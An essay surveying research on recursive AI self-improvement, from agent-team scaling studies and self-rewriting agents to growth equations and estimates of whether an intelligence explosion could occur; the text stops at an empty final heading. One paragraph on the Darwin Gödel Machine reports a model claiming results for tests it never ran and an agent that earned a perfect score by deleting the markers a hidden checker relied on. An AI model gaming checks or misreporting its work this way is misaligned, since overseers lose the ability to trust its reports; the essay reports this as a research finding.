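Researchers have begun to measure these effects in small groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task set. A team had roughly the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, 81% higher than the 0.349 for single agents, because team members could look into different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams wasted effort on jobs such as checking an inventory that every member could already see.

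Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teamwork might therefore help less as models improve. But the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so this isn't a firm rule.

Millions of copies would add labour rather than split a fixed budget. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested this by giving each agent its own graphics processor. The agents entered 30 past machine-learning competitions, and their score was their average percentile among the entrants. After 72 hours, one agent scored 63.5, four scored 76.5 and eight scored 76.0, so the last four added nothing measurable. Most of the benefit depended on agents building on each other's solutions, since eight agents that always started from scratch scored only 65.2. Extra computing power didn't explain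 all of the benefit, because eight agents that shared solutions beat one by 7.5 points in the longest comparison using the same total processor time. A formula fitted to the results implies that the best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget. With a hundred times the budget, it would be best to run ten times as many agents for ten times as long.

Other experiments found that parallel work mostly saves time. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 1, 3, 7 or 15 workers the same total number of tokens, with an adviser agent that assigned each worker an experiment. When the task was to speed up a piece of low-level code, one worker took 98 hours and fifteen took 15. Their final programs were almost equally fast, at 1,109 and 1,107 processor cycles. On four large programming projects, fifteen workers were about seven times as fast as one, but the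 number of workers that gave the best result varied by project. Most settings had only one run, so some of that variation is probably due to chance. When the adviser stopped assigning work, the workers repeatedly built the same feature.

In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one solution step by step beat generating many separate solutions at every token budget, although combining the two worked best. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports modest gains from delegation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.49 to 0.51 alone and 0.50 to 0.56 when it could hand work to copies of itself. The best team cost $4.93 and the best solo agent cost $2.81.

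These groups had at most about fifteen members, and their tasks had clear measures of success, so the results are weak evidence of what a million agents could do on an open research problem. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work, then testing how far better coordination tools move that point.

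### Does a fast collective count as superintelligence?

Under DeepMind's definition, a collective counts as a superintelligence if it outperforms large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues chose this threshold partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a group begins. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence.

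Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded the scientific community because it isn't a single intellect. A collective of copies comes closer, since its members could share goals and memories, and anyone could talk to it through one of them. Whether it counts as a single intellect seems to me mostly a choice about how to use the word "intellect".

 

What a collective of human-level AIs could do depends on the task. A large amount of human-level work is enough to translate a large program into another programming language, because the job divides into parts and tests reveal mistakes. It may not be enough to solve a problem that needs an unusual idea. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

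Adding members helps a group find unusual ideas if the members can recognise a good one. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-million chance of having a particular idea. If a million members try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If they are copies that all make the same attempt, the chance stays at one in a million. Adding members doesn't help if no member or combination of members could have the idea.

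### A million physicists in 1900

Could a million competent physicists with the knowledge of 1900, none as gifted as Einstein, find general relativity if they thought a hundred times as fast as people do? Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. At their speed, fifteen years of thought would take about eight weeks.

They would have plenty to work with. Physicists in 1900 had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. They knew that experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Genewein and colleagues consider a harder case, a language model trained only on knowledge from before Newton, which would lack calculus, universal gravitation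 and electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

Other people also came close to parts of relativity. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, and David Hilbert was working towards the final equations of general relativity at almost the same time as Einstein. However, all three were more than competent, and Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory a few months earlier.

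The steps also had to come roughly in order. Einstein needed special relativity before he could see what was wrong with Newton's gravity, and he needed the link between gravity and acceleration before he had a reason to use curved geometry. A million physicists couldn't work on all the steps at once, but they could try many candidates for each.

They might have more trouble telling which candidate was right. General relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit, but so does a tiny change to the exponent in Newton's law, which the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed in 1894. Measuring how much the sun bends starlight would help decide between them, but astronomers at the time had to wait for a total eclipse to do that, however fast they could think.

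A million physicists with different hunches would probably have found general relativity well before 1915, even if they had to wait for an eclipse to confirm it. Copies of a single physicist would start with the same assumptions, so if the original took the ether for granted, a million copies might have spent the eight weeks producing ether theories.

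## How AI systems improve AI systems

A million AI researchers speed up AI progress only if their work ends up in better AI systems. Suppose a company leaves all of its research to AI systems and asks them for a better language model. One turn of the loop would go roughly like this:

1. Propose an idea. One of the systems reads earlier results and suggests a change, such as a new rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training.
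2. Write the code for it.
3. Run a small experiment. The system trains two models, each perhaps a thousandth of the size of the real one, with and without the change.
4. Judge the result. The system repeats the comparison to rule out luck and checks that the gain isn't due to a mistake, such as test questions leaking into the training data.
5. Scale it up. Some changes help small models but not large ones, so the system tries the idea at several larger sizes.
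6. Train the successor. The company combines the changes that survived into one large training run, which can take three months or more.
7. Put the successor to work on the next round of ideas.

The first four steps may take only hours or days, so the systems would repeat them many times for each successor they train. Some improvements could also help the current systems before the successor is ready. A company can give its current model better tools or train it further after the main training run, and Chan and colleagues point out that improved software can be used in further research almost immediately.

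### Design, knowledge and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues sort the ways AI could improve itself into three kinds, each with a counterpart in human history. The first is changing the system's design, including its code, learning method or chips, much as genetic evolution changed the human brain. The second is accumulating knowledge, which includes any output that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of training examples. Its human counterpart is culture. The third is division of labour, in which agents specialise and get more done with the same resources, and the group uses the freed resources for more agents and further specialisation.

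Human genes have changed too slowly to explain recent progress. Genewein and colleagues credit it mainly to culture and secondarily to division of labour. Einstein, for example, needed the physics and mathematics that others had written down, and he needed other people to grow his food.

AI systems may depend more on changes to their design, because they can edit their own code in minutes. It's less clear how much division of labour will add. Today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, such as one general model given different instructions for each role. The experiments with teams of up to fifteen agents also fixed each team's size and budget in advance, so they couldn't show whether savings from specialisation would let a team grow further.

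### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software and its goal. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches for a proof that switching to some new code would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the switch if it finds one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the program may also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, so it can improve its method of improvement.

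A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and such proofs are hard to get. For example, a tool that runs tests might help a programming agent in the setup it was designed for but confuse the agent in another, and nobody can deduce beforehand which will happen. Genewein and colleagues add that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Some good changes may therefore have no proof. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, so there are no gains to measure.

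The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one programming agent, consisting of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its harness. The new version then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

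After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvements transferred less consistently between tests. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the original agent's 20%.

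To test whether better agents were also better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change. This version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system continued to improve. This is fairly good evidence that earlier improvements helped the agents make later ones. But the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to modify all stayed fixed. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and it's unclear whether a longer run would have kept improving.

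Zhang and colleagues also had the system try to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes reported results for tests it had never run. They had the harness mark every real use of a tool, and a hidden checker looked for those marks in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes, but it had removed the marks, so the checker found nothing and the fault remained. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2.

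The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its tests and its self-modification both being programming tasks. If the tests were about writing poetry, an agent that improved at them wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. The agents also follow a hand-written procedure for choosing their next improvement, which they can't change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can rewrite both.

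Researchers let programs called hyperagents practise on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then moved the programs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and held the part that makes improvements fixed for 50 rounds. An untrained version of that part typically produced a grader that scored zero, while one that had practised on the earlier tasks produced a grader that scored 0.62. Moving only the part that did the earlier tasks gave a score of 0.10. The skill at making improvements therefore carried over to the new task. The zero is a little misleading, though, because the starting grader failed to give answers in the required format.

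The advantage looks smaller in a longer test. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice seems to have saved time without raising the final score much. Some of the hyperagents' inventions look like ordinary good research habits, such as keeping notes on past attempts and recording which changes helped. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the scoring all stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

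*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Searching for better algorithms

A system can also search for better versions of a program other than itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes such a system. A person states the problem, supplies a first program that works, even if badly, and writes an evaluator that scores candidates automatically. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code, with a fast model producing many ideas and a stronger one producing fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs and scores the resulting programs, and AlphaEvolve bases its next proposals on the best programs so far.

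Google has used several of the results in its own data centres and AI training. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made a key piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Together, these two figures imply that this piece took up only about a twentieth of the training time. On a three-month run, a 1% saving is slightly less than a day.

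AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used piece of AI code by as much as 32.5%. When Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had taken two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that previously took people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

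AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on, which closes the loop. But neither announcement includes a measurement of whether the savings made the next discoveries come sooner, and the effect of a 1% saving would be hard to detect. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve also doesn't improve its own way of searching. The same paper mentions a newer system, MetaSkill-Evolve, which improves its work quickly and, more slowly, the skill it uses to make improvements.

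People still do an important part of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints in their problems and stating them so that the search led to valid solutions.

### Learning from self-made data

DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi without studying any human games. Its neural network takes a position and suggests promising moves. A search then explores where those moves lead, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who will win, a step known as distillation. The next search starts from a better network, so it finds better moves.

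Genewein and colleagues count AlphaZero's improvement as accumulated knowledge, because the program's design never changes. The rules of the game and the learning method also stay fixed. AlphaZero built on its gains from one round to the next, going from random play to well past the best humans before its rating levelled off.

Language models can learn in a similar way from tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that succeeded. This works best on problems the model can solve occasionally. If it succeeds 10% of the time, sixteen attempts will include at least one success in about 81% of cases (1 − 0.9^16). If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that falls to under 2%, and the model usually learns nothing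 from the problem. As the model improves, it can learn from problems that used to be too hard, so gains can lead to further gains as long as a person or a system supplies harder problems and a way to check the answers.

Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this approach well, but they expect advances in fields such as biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. Learning about people looks more like biology in this respect. A system can generate a million conversations with imaginary people, but those conversations won't show how real people would have answered.

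A model that trains on everything it writes, without any check, tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that rare patterns disappear. Suppose a model produces an unusual but correct sentence pattern once in every thousand sentences, and its successor trains on a thousand of those sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the pattern never appears, leaving the successor no example to learn from. Each generation can lose more patterns this way, and it also learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that even a tiny fraction of unchecked model-written data can stop a larger training set from improving performance.

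AlphaZero trains on its own output too, but the rules of chess determine who won each game, and that result is information the network didn't already have. A test suite provides the same kind of information about a program, although a model may learn to pass the tests without doing what they were meant to measure.

### Automating the research itself

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that covers more of the loop. It comes up with research ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. The experiments form a branching tree. At each branch, a language model writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code immediately. If the code fails, the system records the error and marks that branch as faulty. If the code works, the system charts the results, and a second model that can read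 images checks the charts for problems such as missing labels or a misleading scale.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, but none was good enough for the main conference, according to HealthManagement's *AI Scientist passes workshop review*, which also mentions weaknesses in the ideas, code and write-ups. Workshop acceptance is a fairly low bar, and three papers are a small sample. The papers get better when the underlying language model does, which Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* describes as a scaling law. This finding is more useful for understanding the self-improvement loop, because it implies that a better model would make a better AI Scientist without any change to the rest of the system.

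The AI Scientist's papers haven't yet contributed to a better model or a better AI Scientist. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, says further research could let the system build on its own earlier discoveries.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to produce models that were better in at least some respects. They asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to design training methods and data that improved scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on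 a test the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used to develop them.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers' methods had to work on the first try. But the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, which suggests that they didn't lack good ideas for this kind of problem. Each failure already had a public test, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on vaguer research tasks, people and AI systems may miss the same errors. The agents improved other models but not themselves, so the study doesn't test whether gains compound.

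*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models could improve a small AI agent over several rounds by retraining its model, rewriting its harness or both. Each had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 to spend on help from a larger "teacher" model. The agents worked on five sets of tasks, from repairing software to customer service. GPT-6 Astra did best, raising the agent's average score from 1.1% to 31.2%. A professionally trained version of the agent's model with a good harness scored 37.4%.

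Most of that progress came at the start. The first version that a researcher tested typically delivered about three quarters of its total gain, and in 25 of 28 successful runs no later step gained as much. This was partly because training and harness changes interfered with each other. A model trained with one harness learns habits that suit that harness, so changing the harness later can make the training harmful. When Xiao and colleagues moved the retrained models into a harness designed by experts, the models' average score fell from 19.8% to 2.6%.

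The researchers also differed in how they responded to poor results. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.8-max found that retraining hadn't helped, decided it needed more data and trained again. Astra compared the retrained model with the original once, saw that the retrained model was worse and gave up on retraining. The two finished with almost the same score, but Astra didn't waste effort on further training. Knowing when to abandon an idea is a research skill needed at every step in the loop.

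Astra was the same model in its last round as in its first and had only gained more information about the problem, so these results don't show that recursive self-improvement levels off. In a full cycle of self-improvement, a stronger successor would take over the research. The results do suggest that repeated feedback alone gives current models only limited gains, at least within a day. According to work cited in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), improvements to a harness on one set of tasks also tend to carry over only partly to new tasks.

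### Designing and making chips

AI systems can also improve the hardware they run on. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit that Google's AI chips use to multiply matrices and proposed a version without them. Engineers checked that the new circuit gave correct results, then added it to the design of an upcoming chip. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing run several times as fast. Both improvements could eventually give AI researchers more computing power.

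This loop is much slower than the software loop. Once a chip is designed, a factory has to make it, engineers have to test it, and builders have to put up a data centre and connect it to a power supply. Chan and colleagues say these manufacturing and construction cycles take years. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another two to make and install. An AI system that designed it instantly would cut the cycle from four years to two, but an even cleverer designer couldn't shorten it further. To go faster, AI systems would have to improve the factories as well, and Genewein and colleagues point out that such physical work can't speed up without limit.

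Chip design has long had its own feedback loop, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. The gains have carried over, since computation per dollar has risen for six decades, but at a roughly steady rate, without the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would need. However, people did most of the design work throughout that period, so better chips could speed up only part of the process.

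## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

A self-improvement loop speeds up only if each discovery helps later research more than it hurts by using up an easy idea.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the fish in the shallows are caught first and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, the US regulator approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort about eighteenfold to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014. Handing the work to AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever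 is working on it.

But unlike human researchers, AI researchers can make discoveries that increase their own numbers. Whether this makes up for new ideas getting harder to find depends on how fast their numbers grow compared with the difficulty.

### The growth equation

Most models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

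Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for software efficiency, so doubling A means that the same hardware can do twice as much work.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
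- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If labour stays constant, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows. Human research has avoided this slowdown by adding people.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the number of copies that the hardware can run. If C is the amount of hardware and A is the efficiency of the software, L = CA, and the equation becomes:

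Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With hardware fixed, each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, so that r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.

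(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. To avoid confusion, call that the growth exponent. It is above 1 whenever λ/β is above 1, but the numbers usually differ. With λ = 1 and r = 1.5, the growth exponent is 1.33.)

In a field that grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. The effort figure counts equipment as well as staff, so r for labour alone would be lower. The falling productivity that Thorstad describes is therefore compatible with an r well above 1. Chip progress didn't explode, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip didn't double the number of engineers in the industry.

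### What r does to the pace

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, then β is 2/3, and each doubling takes 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times as long as the one before, so the second takes 9.5 months and the third 7.6. If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
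| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 52 months | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) | 57.6 months | 20 years | 164 years |

In the r = 1.5 column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings take a total of only 12/(1 − 0.794), or about 58 months. A passes every finite level before then, so its curve against time has a vertical asymptote at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

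In the r = 0.8 column, progress fades but never stops. A still grows with the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but faster than a straight line. Progress could still be rapid with r below 1, because full automation could bring a large jump in speed at the start. If automation made progress ten times as fast overnight, with r at 0.8 and λ at 1, the growth rate wouldn't fall back to its old level until efficiency had risen ten-thousandfold. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into every year without any further acceleration.

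The pace depends on λ as well as r. If r is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the asymptote moves from month 58 to month 110.

### Why nothing reaches the asymptote

In the r = 1.5 example, the fortieth doubling takes about an hour, but large training runs now take three months or more. Long before the fortieth doubling, something the equation leaves out would have to determine the pace of progress.

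Ord thinks the most likely candidate is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain fed back into research immediately, but real AI systems improve in rounds. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are.

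An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations take a finite total time, and it requires the gains to add up without limit. Ord shows that these two conditions are also sufficient. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both. In it, AI researchers running on computers double computing speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

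Whether A reaches an asymptote depends surprisingly little on the size of the gains. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years (a year, then half a year, then a third). Those times add up to infinity, so A never reaches an asymptote, even if each round multiplies it by a much larger factor than the last. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and A reaches an asymptote even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

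This is why the doubling time can be misleading. If every round takes three months but each brings a bigger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the curve still has no vertical asymptote.

In a continuous model, growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote, meaning that A stays finite at every date. Ord's example is Ȧ = A log A, whose solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 25 million after two. This equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

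Only a narrow range of continuous equations produce faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches an asymptote, and Ord admits that a little duplicated work could move a real process out of that range. But if there is a minimum generation time, this becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth. For example, if AI capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never reach an asymptote, though someone who saw those first three months might conclude that one was coming.

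Suppose that in the r = 1.5 example each round doubles A but can't take less than three months. The first seven doublings take about 47 months, as before. Each later doubling takes three months, so there have been about eleven by month 58, and A has grown about two thousandfold. Efficiency then keeps growing sixteenfold a year.

Ord considers it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, accelerate while the generation time falls, become a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally plateau. The standard equation might describe the acceleration well but be useless for anything after it.

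### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates of r, covering computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). For each field, it compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), but not for the other two fields (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71). Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

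The data are limited. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", shortcuts between layers that owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some software advances pay off only in very large models, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips. If so, r would be lower with hardware fixed. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates could also be too low, because some earlier analyses used figures for software progress that were too low.

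Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with a method that doesn't rely on papers. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computation gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 for an intelligence explosion. If AI labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of computation for experiments, the effective r could be a third of any of these figures. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two versions of their model.

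### Ten times as fast in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly fully automated research might speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to halve the computation needed for training. Progress is ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

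The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r never falls, and that neither computation nor data runs short. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right.

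The ratio r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. The 17-month estimate is therefore fairly robust if r is around 1.4, and the larger doubt is about r itself. A bigger problem is that with the original numbers, the curve reaches its asymptote about two months after the tenfold mark, so the estimate comes from a stretch where the equation is close to breaking down. Economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

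### More labour or greater intelligence

In all these calculations, a better A gives the developer more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore thinks "labour explosion" is a more accurate name for what the models describe. Ho and Whitfill say infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Ord regards the labour model as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was the better use of their time. That seems right if the growth in labour is real, but it doesn't provide a model of growth in intelligence. It isn't clear exactly what "twice as intelligent" means, and nobody knows whether such a researcher would be worth two ordinary ones or two thousand. Intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which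 would lower r.

Tadepalli partly fills this gap by separating efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. People do the remaining tasks, which limits total output. With the model's values, if AI can do half of the tasks, a fixed human staff can produce at most about six times as much research as it would alone, however many copies of the AI are running. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Greater capability isn't enough by itself either, because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

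Suppose that efficiency rises as A^η and the share of tasks left to people falls as A^(−μ). Then r is λη/β for efficiency and λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability, where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The lower value eventually determines growth, so an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range.

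The capability figure is based on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes with a 50% success rate, and it has doubled every four to seven months. Ord is wary of using it to track an explosion, because a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in METR's test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

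### How near is the threshold?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the self-improvement loop into three links: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much capabilities rise with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capabilities. If the product of these three effects is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or hardware.

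They put the first link at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% per point.

Nobody has measured the third link properly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Between the launch of the company's coding agent in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, its models gained 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They think the engineers probably overestimated their speedup, so the true figure may be lower still. But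 the gain per point seems to be rising, and the average could hide a much higher return on the last few points.

Crossing the threshold might accelerate progress only temporarily. Suppose that a training run consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and that AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the run would still need half as much computation as before. Further progress would then depend on improving the other process.

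Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in abilities where a computer can check the results, such as improving algorithms, than in broad abilities.

They also consider a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This could accelerate progress even when r is below 1, but they expect it to work more slowly.

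### The numbers that decide the outcome

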